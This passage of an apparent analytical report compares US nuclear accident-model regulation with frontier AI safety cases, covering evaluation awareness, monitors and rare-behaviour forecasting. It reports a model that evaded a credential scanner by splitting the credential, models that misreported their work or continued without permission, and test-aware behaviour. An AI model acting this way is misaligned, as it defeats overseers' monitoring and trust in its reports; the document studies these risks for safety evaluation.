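The corrections reached the NRC through the error-reporting part of the 1988 rule. Once errors or changes add up to more than 50 °F, the owner's 30-day report must also propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. If the corrected result breaks one of the limits, the owner must propose immediate steps to bring the plant back into compliance. Vendors must separately report defects that matter for safety, as AREVA did.

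Owners usually estimate an error's effect and add it to a running total instead of repeating the whole analysis. Chris Jackson of the NRC told the committee that he would not press a plant to act early over a 20 °F error, but might take stronger action over a 200 °F error.

With methods based on random sampling, a new set of random inputs can shift the result by more than 50 °F on its own, so an analyst making the estimate has to rerun the same cases with the corrected formula. Rerunning only the hottest few takes less computation but is unreliable, because a case with old fuel that was cooler before the correction may now be the hottest. The committee heard that some plant analyses had produced surprising results, and NRC staff had gone to Westinghouse to audit five of them.

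The duty to report also applies only to errors that someone has recognised. It does not require vendors to look for new data that might contradict an approved code.

### Should approval expire?

The NRC tried to close this gap when it approved PRIME, General Electric's replacement fuel code. Every five years the vendor must send a letter that identifies new data and shows whether they change the code's predictions or its uncertainty. Clifford expected to attach similar conditions to future approvals.

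Committee members disagreed about the idea. Sam Armijo feared "perpetual requalification", with vendors and regulators reviewing piles of data that changed nothing. Graham Wallis, a consultant to the committee, pointed out that the condition could discourage research, since each discovery would create more work. William Shack replied that most of the letters would only confirm that the new data agreed with the old, and that the condition put the responsibility on the vendors, where it belonged. Shack's reply is persuasive for a phenomenon like conductivity, where experiments take years and new results are few.

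The staff were also considering approvals that expire after a fixed time, as an IAEA review had recommended. Armijo accepted this in principle but wanted a period much longer than five years, and he agreed when Wallis suggested 20.

Michael Corradini raised the more practical difficulty that finding out a model is wrong is not enough if its replacement then takes 10 or 15 years to develop, review and adopt. Withdrawing an old approval is also difficult, because plants' licences cite the old codes and the NRC has to justify imposing new requirements on existing plants. In February 2013 Westinghouse had not yet submitted the fuel code that would correct the problem for its pressurized-water reactors, and NRC staff hoped to approve it by 2015. Until then, the owners of those reactors had to rely on estimated corrections to their old results.

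## What does the US regulator require of an accident model, and what is it changing?

The fuel codes that left out thermal conductivity degradation had all passed an NRC review. Since December 2005, the agency's Regulatory Guide 1.203 has described how to build and test a model that should pass one. NRC (2006) announced the guide and a matching section of the manual that the agency's reviewers use. The manual requires reviewers to verify that a model is adequate for the accident in question. Developers can meet this requirement by estimating the uncertainty or by showing that the results are conservative.

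### Twenty steps, starting before the model exists

CSAU started from a finished code and one accident. The 2005 guide's procedure, the Evaluation Model Development and Assessment Process (EMDAP), covers any transient or accident and starts before anyone has written the model. An evaluation model here means the whole calculation, including the codes, inputs, assumptions and procedures.

EMDAP rests on six principles. The developer should work out what the model must do, assemble experiments that match those requirements, build the model, and judge whether it is adequate. The other two principles, quality assurance and thorough documentation, apply throughout. The first four correspond to the process's four elements, which contain 20 steps:

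- **Requirements (steps 1 to 4).** The developer specifies the purpose, the type of accident and the type of plant, then chooses the figures of merit. Next come the systems, components and processes that the model must represent, and a ranking of the phenomena.
- **Evidence (steps 5 to 9).** The developer sets objectives for the experimental evidence, analyses scaling, and collects existing tests or runs new ones. Two further steps estimate how far the size of each facility distorted its results and how large the measurement errors are.
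- **The model (steps 10 to 12).** The developer writes a development plan, decides on the model's structure and adds closure relations.
- **Adequacy (steps 13 to 20).** The developer checks the parts and then the whole, and ends by working out the model's biases and uncertainties.

In the bottom-up check (steps 13 to 15), the developer examines the closure relations one by one, asking where each formula came from, whether it applies to the conditions of the accident, how well it matches separate-effects tests, and whether it holds at full size. TRAC's formulas for emergency-water bypass would have done badly on this check.

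The top-down check (steps 16 to 19) covers the complete model. The developer examines whether the basic equations and numerical method can represent the accident, whether the model can simulate the plant's components, and how well it reproduces integral tests. In step 19, the developer looks for errors that change with the size of the facility.

Each check can catch errors that the other misses. Formulas that are sound individually can still give wrong results when combined, and a complete model can match a test because two errors cancel, as in the old fuel codes. If the model fails either check, the developer goes back to an earlier step, corrects the model and tests again.

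| | CSAU | EMDAP |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | One accident, one plant, an existing code | A class of accidents and plants, possibly no code yet |
| Steps | 14 | 20, in four elements |
| Expert ranking | Step 3, to limit what analysts must quantify | Step 4, also to decide what to build and test |
| Scaling | Step 10, after most comparisons with tests | Step 6, before the tests are complete, and again in steps 8, 15 and 19 |
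| Weakness in the code | Measured or bounded, then added to the result | Can send the developer back to change the model |
| Result | A peak temperature with a probability | A decision on adequacy, with biases and uncertainties |

The early scaling analysis is probably the most useful change. The CSAU group could correct its bypass error only because the full-size tests at UPTF supplied the data in time. A developer who analyses scaling at step 6 learns which tests are missing while there may still be time and money to run them.

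The guide allows a lighter version of the twenty-step process for small changes to an approved model. How much lighter depends on how new the model is compared with one already accepted, how complex the accident is, how conservative the model is, and how much the plant's design or operation is changing. An engineer who replaces one heat-transfer formula in a conservative model of a simple event might need only a few steps, while a vendor with a new code for a new type of reactor would need all twenty. In either case, deciding whether the model is adequate is a matter of judgement, because the process has no general numerical pass mark.

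### Approving the process instead of the model

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to rewrite its regulations. One of the rules the NRC proposed in response, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, was published on 16 July 2026. It covers subjects from emergency planning to licence renewal, and the NRC estimated that it would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion. Several parts would change how plant owners model accidents.

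At present, an owner who wants to change a calculation method described in the plant's safety report usually needs a licence amendment. The main exceptions are when the NRC has already approved the new method for that use, and when the owner changes only an element of the old method and the results are conservative or essentially the same. When the NRC wrote this test in 1999, it wanted to give owners little freedom to adopt methods that made results less conservative. It now argues that the test discourages owners from adopting better tools.

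Under a new section, 50.221, an owner could set up a programme for verification (checking that the code solves its equations correctly), validation (comparing it with experiments) and uncertainty quantification. Once the NRC had approved the programme for a particular method, the owner could change that method without further review if the new version met the programme's credibility criteria. The rigour of the checks would depend on the risk from an error in the model. The NRC rejected a single generic programme because reactors and their physics differ too much. It cited the US Food and Drug Administration's 2023 guidance on model credibility as a precedent.

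In its letter of 24 July 2026, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards described this as a route for models of low or medium risk. The NRC expected the programme to help advanced reactors in particular, since their developers could update models as operating data came in, but the committee thought that established vendors would find it attractive because they already have the test data and experience, and that developers of advanced reactors might find it difficult to use.

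The history of the fuel codes supports both sides of the argument about self-approval. Westinghouse's owners waited years for a corrected code, and a programme like this might have shortened the wait. But the developers of the old codes had also validated them, using gas measurements that the codes matched for the wrong reason. A programme run by the model's developer would need a way to look for contradictory data, or it could approve the same kind of mistake more quickly.

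### How rare must an accident be?

The proposal also defines which accidents need a conservative analysis. A draft guide, DG-1454, sorts them by the frequency of the initiating event, such as a pipe break, per reactor per year:

| Frequency | Category | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ or more | Design basis event | Traditional conservative methods, to show that safety-related equipment can cope |
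| From 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁴ | Beyond design basis event | Realistic conditions and best-estimate methods, with an evaluation of the main uncertainties |
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Not credible | None, unless another regulation requires it |

A frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor per year means roughly one event a century across a fleet of about 95 reactors. Analysts must use the upper 95% confidence bound on the frequency, so a poorly understood event is more likely to count as a design basis event. If the best estimate is 3 × 10⁻⁵ and the upper bound is five times that, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, the event falls in the top category.

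In the middle category, analysts may also count on ordinary equipment that the event has not disabled. They must still look for cliff-edge effects, where a small change in conditions makes the outcome much worse. The definitions would be mandatory only for applications submitted at least 180 days after a final rule took effect.

The NRC's slides for a public meeting on 5 August, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), give Regulatory Guide 1.203 as an example of a "traditional conservative" method. The label is odd because the guide's process grew out of CSAU and accepts realistic models. The NRC may have meant the pessimistic assumptions in such analyses, such as the failure of one safety system, but it does not explain the label in the slides.

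The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called the overall approach viable but pointed out a conflict with the Licensing Modernization Project, a risk-informed method that some developers of advanced reactors use. That method uses the frequency of a whole sequence of events, while DG-1454 uses the frequency of the initiating event. Suppose a pipe breaks with a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year and a pump then fails one time in 100. The break is a design basis event under DG-1454, but the sequence has a frequency of only 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year. The NRC chose initiating events because working out sequences would usually require a full risk assessment. The committee suggested adding limits on consequences in each category, since risk depends on consequences as well as frequency.

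It also questioned the draft guide's claim that a design that complies with the existing regulations automatically has enough defence in depth (several independent layers of protection). Those regulations were developed from experience with water-cooled reactors, and a reactor with a different coolant may have different weak points.

### The largest breaks

The proposed changes to the emergency cooling rules are voluntary. Under a new section, 50.46a, an owner could divide pipe breaks at a "transition break size". Smaller breaks would keep today's analysis requirements, while larger ones would become beyond-design-basis accidents. The larger group includes a complete break of the biggest pipe, the accident CSAU was built to analyse.

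The plant would still have to be able to cope with these breaks. But the analyst would no longer have to assume a single failure or the loss of outside power, and could count on equipment that is not safety-grade. The NRC describes the calculation as a best estimate at expected operating conditions, "without biases or uncertainties". This would drop the requirement, which the agency introduced in 1988, to show compliance at a high level of probability for such breaks.

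In the CSAU demonstration, the highest mean temperature, corrected for known errors, was 1272 °F (689 °C), and the highest 95% value was 1572 °F (856 °C). In that case, an owner who could use the mean would gain 300 °F of margin. There is also some tension with DG-1454, under which best-estimate analyses of rare events must evaluate the main uncertainties. The two texts may be compatible if that evaluation can be brief, but the NRC will need to clarify which standard applies to a large break.

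The dividing line came from expert judgement. For a 2008 report, the NRC asked a panel to estimate how often pipes of different sizes would break because of degradation. The agency took a frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year as its starting point. For pressurized-water reactors, the panel's 95th-percentile estimates matched that frequency to pipes with an inside diameter of 6 to 10 inches. The NRC then adjusted the size upward to cover uncertainty and causes the panel had not considered. The surge line, which joins the main circuit to the tank that controls its pressure, has an inside diameter of 10 to 11 inches. The main pipes are about 30 inches across, with seven to nine times the area and much thicker walls, so the gap between the two sizes made a convenient boundary.

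The staff also checked other causes. Dropped loads and stuck valves did not change their conclusion. An earthquake would directly break a main pipe only if the pipe already had a crack about 30% of the way through the wall and 145 degrees around it. The estimated frequency of breaks caused by collapsing supports was about 10⁻⁶ a year, but this came from studies of only two plants, and the NRC acknowledged that the result varies greatly from plant to plant.

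Owners who adopted the section could ask to raise power, keep fuel in the core longer or let emergency diesels start more slowly, subject to limits on the added risk. Some changes could improve safety, for example by tuning the cooling system for small breaks, which are more likely than large ones. But higher power could increase the risk of a radioactive release.

### Fuel that escapes from its cladding

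The main reason for reviving this idea, which NRC staff had drafted in 2010, is fuel dispersal. When cladding overheats, it can swell and burst. The regulators who wrote the 1973 rule expected this but assumed that the pellets would stay inside the rod. Above a local burn-up of about 55 GWd/t, pellets can break into fine fragments, slide down into the swollen section and escape through the opening. The peak cladding temperature does not indicate where those fragments go.

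Experimenters discovered the fragmentation in the early 1980s. The NRC decided that the pessimistic assumptions in Appendix K more than covered the extra heat in the swollen section, gave the issue a low priority, and dropped it in 1995, expecting the newer realistic methods to account for it. In a Halden test in April 2006, a fuel rod at 91.5 GWd/t lost a large amount of fuel through its burst cladding, and more than 40% of the fuel had turned almost to powder. In 2008 NRC researchers concluded that the licensing limit, an average of 62 GWd/t for the most heavily used rod, was "probably low enough" to prevent a significant loss of fuel.

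Owners now want to exceed 62 GWd/t, with uranium enriched above the usual 5%. Researchers do not yet fully understand how loose fragments would move through the circuit or whether water could cool them. The NRC sponsored a PIRT on these consequences, and the panel's findings informed a draft guide, DG-1434.

The proposal would let owners avoid most of that question by calculation. If realistic assumptions show that few or no rods burst in a large break, the calculation will show little or no fuel escaping. Suppose a heavily used rod bursts at 800 °C. It would stay intact at the CSAU demonstration's highest mean temperature but burst at the highest 95% value. The choice between a mean and an upper bound could therefore determine whether the analyst has to consider dispersal.

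The NRC's justification is that large breaks are extremely unlikely. That is a reasonable basis for spending less effort on them, but a weaker one for leaving out the uncertainty. The consequences of fuel dispersal are so poorly known that it matters how confident anyone can be that the rods would stay intact. An owner could also try to show that escaped fuel stays coolable, and the new definition of coolability would cover fuel in the coolant circuit and the containment as well as in the core.

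### What happens to the temperature limit

The new section would also address cladding embrittlement. The present limits of 2200 °F and 17% oxidation are meant to keep the cladding ductile, but an NRC research programme that began in 1997 found that they may not always do so. Cladding absorbs hydrogen as it corrodes in normal operation, and this hydrogen speeds up embrittlement by oxygen in an accident. Oxygen can also enter the cladding from the fuel side. After long enough in hot steam, the protective oxide layer can change crystal structure and crack, letting in more hydrogen.

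NRC researchers recommended new criteria in 2008. The staff sent a draft final rule to the commissioners in 2016, and the commissioners returned it in April 2024, asking for a more risk-informed approach. The 2026 proposal incorporates the findings, but only for owners who choose the new section. For other owners, the NRC would continue its annual safety assessments and decide later whether to require more.

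For those who opt in, 2200 °F would move from the regulation to a draft guide, DG-1263, as an acceptable upper limit for zirconium alloys, though some cladding might need a lower one. Since a guide describes one acceptable method, an applicant could propose a different limit without an exemption from the regulation. The 2200 °F limit stays in the existing section 50.46 for everyone else. In July 2025 the NRC had denied a petition to replace that limit.

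### Comments and speed

The NRC had sought comments on the fuel changes in 2023, when it published an outline of its reasoning. It received 15 submissions, seven of them from nuclear companies and trade associations and one from an advocacy group, the Union of Concerned Scientists. The staff had recommended keeping a limit on uranium shipments unchanged, but they changed their minds after companies objected that the cost estimate left out shipping.

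Most commenters also supported raising the design limit on the calculated radiation dose to control room operators in an accident, which is now 5 rem. Supporters of an increase generally suggested 25 rem. The NRC proposed 10 rem, or up to 25 where a plant's risk justifies it. Other commenters were concerned about the change, and the agency attributed their concern partly to confusion with the separate limits on workers' actual exposure.

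The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the 2026 proposal "at a high level". In its July letter, the committee did not review the fuel and emergency-cooling changes. It had advised on those in February 2025, three months before the executive order. It warned that the breadth and speed of the work could produce contradictions, and urged the staff to use the comment period to find and correct them. It also cautioned that removing prescriptive requirements could create safety vulnerabilities.

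The comment period lasted 46 days and closed on 31 August. The NRC estimated in August that it would publish the final rule in December 2026, five months after the proposal. In 1987 and 1988, the NRC took 18 months to go from proposal to publication on the emergency-cooling rule alone.

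## Does frontier AI meet the conditions that CSAU relies on?

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, have no equivalent of an NRC-approved accident model. Some have instead begun to adopt the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case can include a calculation like CSAU's as one piece of evidence, but its writers also have to explain why the calculation is relevant and what else could go wrong.

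### How far developers have taken the idea

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) planned to sketch such arguments for models more advanced than those of the time. According to Feakins and colleagues, its researchers have since written several templates. One is an argument that a model is not capable of a serious cyberattack, and another is an argument that a developer could keep a model under control.

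In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and whatever earns a high score is reinforced. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and said the emergent complexity at each new level of capability made it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

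The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn described the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026). The document has to cover the model's training, the sandbox that confines it and the live monitoring. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report, and the training team must answer it. Senior reviewers then read the case, and any of them can veto the run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

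### One scenario and one figure of merit

The CSAU group studied one pipe break in one plant. OpenAI's guidelines are also fairly narrow. They cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. The developer chooses the tasks and surroundings during training, but users choose them once a general-purpose model is on sale.

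A figure of merit is harder to find. OpenAI has engaged four outside organisations to assess its models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

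Assessors can investigate each of these claims, but none is a quantity with a limit. Counting known incidents would not provide such a quantity either. The Business Times reported in *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour* that OpenAI warned its published cases do not show how often models act against their developers' intentions.

On 30 November OpenAI suggested common thresholds that developers should not cross without sufficient safeguards. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted to define them partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity would be a surrogate for dangerous capability, as peak cladding temperature is for a coolable core. Regulators could heat cladding in a laboratory to find out when it became brittle, but nobody has a comparable experiment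 to show at what perplexity people lose control of a model.

### A frozen version

A developer can freeze a model by saving its weights, the numbers it learned in training. But the model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, tools and monitors, and on how much computing it may use on a task, since AISI has shown that raising the usual cap changes measured capability. The frozen version therefore has to include these too, much as a frozen nuclear method includes the rules for using the code.

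Evidence about one version may not apply to the next. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to a model less than a month old. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a report that the new model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to continue without permission. A training run is even harder to cover with evidence, because the model changes throughout. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this by requiring a plan to pause all affected runs if a new problem could invalidate the safety case.

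### Forecasting failures that no one has seen

TRAC is separate from the plant, so it can calculate a pipe break that has never happened. AI evaluators usually run the system itself, which avoids the errors of closure relations but lets them observe only the situations they create.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a predictive calculation. Its method uses tests of only hundreds or thousands of queries to forecast failures among the billions that models receive. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply if someone asks again, so the method estimates each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. It then extrapolates from the ten queries with the highest probabilities.

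The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. If p is the highest probability expected among n queries, the method assumes that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose p is 10⁻³ for 100 queries and 10⁻² for 1000. Then −log₁₀ p has shrunk from 3 to 2, a factor of two-thirds. For 10,000 queries it should be about 1.33, so p is about 5%, and for 100,000 it should be about 0.89, so p is about 13%.

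With Wilks's theorem, it would take about 300,000 queries to bound the worst one in 100,000 with 95% confidence. Jones and colleagues can use 1000 because they assume a shape for the tail of the distribution, which Wilks's theorem does not require.

In the main experiment, they used a model to write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They split the queries into small test sets and larger simulated deployments, and compared their forecasts with a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the test queries. The table converts the average errors into factors, so 10 means a forecast was typically ten times too high or too low.

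| Quantity forecast | Tail method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability of any query | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability (1000 test queries) | 6 | 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one specific harmful output (1000 test queries) | 20 | 320 |

Jones and colleagues stressed that 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. Over a wider range of settings, 72% of their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were that accurate. If the average error in the table's first row covers the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by a typical factor of at least 3000. Many of these probabilities were tiny, so even a large factor could be a small absolute error. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

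They got better results in a smaller, more realistic experiment, where they repeatedly sampled whole answers and looked for a key word from the instructions. The typical error for the highest probability was a factor of about 1.5, and they correctly predicted whether that probability would exceed one half 75% of the time.

This predictive success has limits. The largest simulated deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test sets, and the models date from 2024. Jones and colleagues left uncertainty bands for individual forecasts to future work, whereas producing such a band was the main purpose of CSAU. They also assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, though they acknowledged that attackers may change their queries in response to the model.

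*PosteriorBench* (2026) compared ways to efficiently produce examples of rare behaviour for study. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline, which samples from the model until the behaviour appears and then trains the model on those examples. The baseline cannot help with a behaviour so rare that sampling never finds it.

### Tests at reduced scale

Evaluators can test a finished AI model at full size, which nuclear engineers cannot do with a reactor. But they have to rely on smaller models to judge whether a larger one should be trained. In August 2026, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and gathered evidence from smaller-scale training and evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

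Designers of a small test plant know which ratios it does not preserve, but AI researchers have no accepted equivalent of the Froude number for predicting when a small model should behave like a large one. They can sometimes measure how a result changes with model size and extrapolate, but the trend may reverse, as TRAC's bypass error did.

Evaluation awareness, a model's tendency to notice that it is being tested, seems to change with model size. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which it increased with size. If that holds, finding that a small model behaves the same in tests and in use is weak evidence that a larger one will too.

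### Tests that the model can recognise

A fuel rod heats up the same way whether or not it is being tested, but a language model may behave differently during a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes evaluations as the main evidence for safety cases across the industry and explains how a model's awareness of being tested can distort them. The model may behave well because it expects to be judged, or badly because it has worked out that a simulation has no consequences.

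*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the internal activity of each of six models to separate test prompts from deployment prompts. Given one prompt of each kind, the probe at each model's best layer would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that it changes the model's behaviour. The probe could also be responding to differences in style between the two sets of prompts, and reporting only the best of many layers can overstate the result.

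If awareness of being tested does change a model's behaviour, more tests will not correct the error. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 1000 ordinary sessions, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Evaluators will measure a rate of one in 10,000, and a million more tests will make them more confident in the wrong figure. Evaluators usually don't know the size or direction of the effect, so they can't correct for it as the CSAU group did for bypass.

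OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block a run. Such a threshold can stop evaluators from trusting bad evidence, but it doesn't show how the model would have behaved in use.

### Evidence that developers have not tuned to

AI developers can tune a model to its evaluations, much as Lewis said code developers tuned their codes to experiments. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused internal access to a model that kept finding ways round its restrictions. OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures, improved the model and added a monitor, then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

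The replay is weak evidence, like PREMIUM's check against the tests the teams had used for fitting. OpenAI got better evidence afterwards, when several weeks of renewed internal use produced no serious circumvention of the safeguards. How strong that evidence is depends on the number of sessions, which OpenAI did not give. A thousand independent sessions without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%.

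Developers can also protect a measurement by keeping it out of training. OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see a model's written step-by-step reasoning. If training rewarded reasoning that looked innocent, a model could learn to write such reasoning while behaving as before, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence.

### A list that is nearly complete

The experts who listed the phenomena for CSAU in 1989 could draw on decades of experiments, while AI developers are still discovering new kinds of failure. OpenAI reported that its long-running model failed in a way that its existing evaluations had not covered. When a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential, the model split the credential into two pieces and put it back together later. Each step could look harmless to a monitor that checked one action at a time. OpenAI concluded that "no fixed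 evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

Mowshowitz raised a related worry about how the guidelines list risks one by one. Listing works best when a system stays the same long enough for people to identify its risks, as has largely been true of water-cooled reactors. A new AI model may do things no earlier model could, so even a complete list may soon be out of date. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues have the same limit, because someone has to name a behaviour before estimating its probability.

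### Useful structure or the appearance of rigour?

Supporters of safety cases can point out that CSAU helped reviewers before its numbers were reliable. A written safety case similarly lets a reviewer see which claims are based on tests, which are based on judgement and which have no evidence. Developers will train and release models before there is a mature theory of AI behaviour, so waiting for one would leave today's decisions to less organised judgement.

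Critics reply that the format can make weak evidence look strong. Feakins and colleagues report an objection by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Safety engineers call the same danger "paper safety", in which a document only confirms a decision already made. Lewis's complaint about CSAU applies more strongly here, because CSAU at least used a code whose errors engineers could measure.

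Feakins and colleagues would keep safety cases, but they object that AI developers tend to write them after building the system, arguing that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers test their engines too, but their main argument is that they designed out the known causes of failure. Feakins and colleagues think a safety case should start before development and continue until the system is retired. The NRC made a similar change when it moved from CSAU to EMDAP. OpenAI's September guidelines partly follow this approach by requiring the safety argument before training continues.

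Greenblatt's objection is strongest against a safety case that ends in a probability. Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues give a developer some basis for a number on a narrow question, such as how often a fixed population of queries will extract dangerous instructions. Developers have no comparable basis for estimating the chance that a model will act against its developer outside a test, so a figure would mostly reflect the opinions of whoever wrote it. Mowshowitz doubted that following all of OpenAI's guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, but he still wanted developers to follow them. That is reasonable, because a safety case can justify stopping more easily than going ahead. One serious gap is enough reason for a reviewer to veto a training run, but a reviewer who finds no gap may have missed one.

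## How could experts rank the phenomena that matter for an AI safety evaluation?

A reviewer looking for gaps in a safety case needs some idea of what the case should cover. Nuclear engineers would get that from a PIRT, but nobody appears to have published one for the behaviour of an AI model.

The nearest thing to a PIRT for AI is the *PRA for AI Framework*, a taxonomy by Wisakanto and colleagues that lists aspects of AI systems but does not rank them. The aspects include autonomy, situational awareness and persistence of intent, all of which could matter when an agent exceeds its authority. The group's method, described in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), adapts the risk analysis that nuclear and aerospace engineers use. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), assessors trace how such aspects could lead to harm and sort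 the risks into broad bands.

Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and her co-authors doubt that nuclear methods transfer easily, because nobody can bound the ways in which a general-purpose AI system might fail. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, likewise consider a full probabilistic analysis impractical for systems built on language models. They recommend qualitative engineering methods, such as listing the ways a system can fail and describing the effects of each, which is close to the first half of a PIRT.

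### Experts who turned benchmark scores into risks

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has come closest to running expert panels of the nuclear kind. For its pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), it asked cybersecurity experts about one step in an imagined attack, in which a criminal group has got into a large company's systems and needs working malware. The experts started from professional forecasters' estimate of a 25% chance of success without AI.

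The organisers then showed the experts five hacking puzzles from a benchmark called Cybench. The fastest human team had needed 7 minutes for the easiest and 330 minutes for the hardest. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success with a language model that could solve that puzzle and nothing harder. They had seven and a half minutes to read and give an estimate, five to discuss it in one of two groups, and two and a half to revise it.

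The experts thought that the models of the time would raise the chance to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%. These figures come from only five people. The organisers invited twenty experts, of whom eleven accepted and seven finished, and excluded two of the seven for misreading the question.

The individual estimates for the fourth puzzle are more informative than the averages:

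| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |

Discussion narrowed the differences within each group but widened the gap between the two groups' averages from 18 to 25 percentage points. Group A concluded that such a model would greatly help criminals with limited skills, while Group B thought that solving tidy puzzles is weak evidence of being able to do the messy work of building real malware. A sponsor who had convened only one group would have missed the main disagreement, because the members of each group largely agreed with one another.

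The experts also asked how strong the company's defences were and how much time the criminals had, which the scenario did not specify. Some said that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty had raised their estimates slightly.

SaferAI then built a larger method, based partly on nuclear practice and described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). It is meant to cover loss of control as well as misuse, but so far it has been tested mainly on cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack. For one of these kinds of attack, nine experts gave two rounds of estimates.

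Their estimates of how much AI would help varied far more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than for probabilities. This is a reason to choose a probability as the figure of merit, although some of the better agreement arises because a probability cannot go above 100%. Murray and his co-authors advised against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

### How well do AI experts predict?

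In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from 169 people, some of them experts in their field and others "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these predictions with what happened. On four measures of AI progress, experts had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters had given them 9.7%. Experts had given a probability of 8.6% to one of these outcomes, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

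Later forecasts were also too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented under the post that this was 5 of 15 problems, so the score could easily move by several points.

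In the most recent example, experts forecast the length of software task that an AI model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The research organisation METR tracks this figure, which was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

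These are forecasts of ability, not rankings of phenomena. But many kinds of misbehaviour, such as finding a way around a block, require ability, so a panel that underestimates the next model's ability will probably rate those phenomena too low. The organisers could ask for two ratings of each phenomenon, one for the current model and one for a model that can work unaided for twice as long.

### A worked example

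Suppose a company gives a coding agent three days to move its billing software to a new database. The agent may change one code repository and use two test servers. It may not touch the live billing system, use other people's passwords or contact outside computers. The figure of merit is the chance that at least one action in a run takes effect outside those limits. Blocked attempts do not count, so the strength of the safeguards affects the ranking. A panel interested only in the model's tendencies would count blocked attempts too.

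The run has four phases. In the first, the agent reads its instructions and finds out what it can access. The second is the long middle of the work. The third occurs whenever the agent meets an obstacle, such as a failed test or a file it cannot open. In the fourth, the agent reports what it has done. A reactor goes through blowdown once, but an agent can meet obstacles many times, so the panel has to consider how often the third phase occurs.

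Two panels of six people rate ten phenomena without talking to each other. The ratings in the table are invented for illustration. H, M and L mean high, medium and low, and Panel A's rating comes first.

| Phase | Phenomenon | Importance, A / B (invented) | Knowledge, A / B (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
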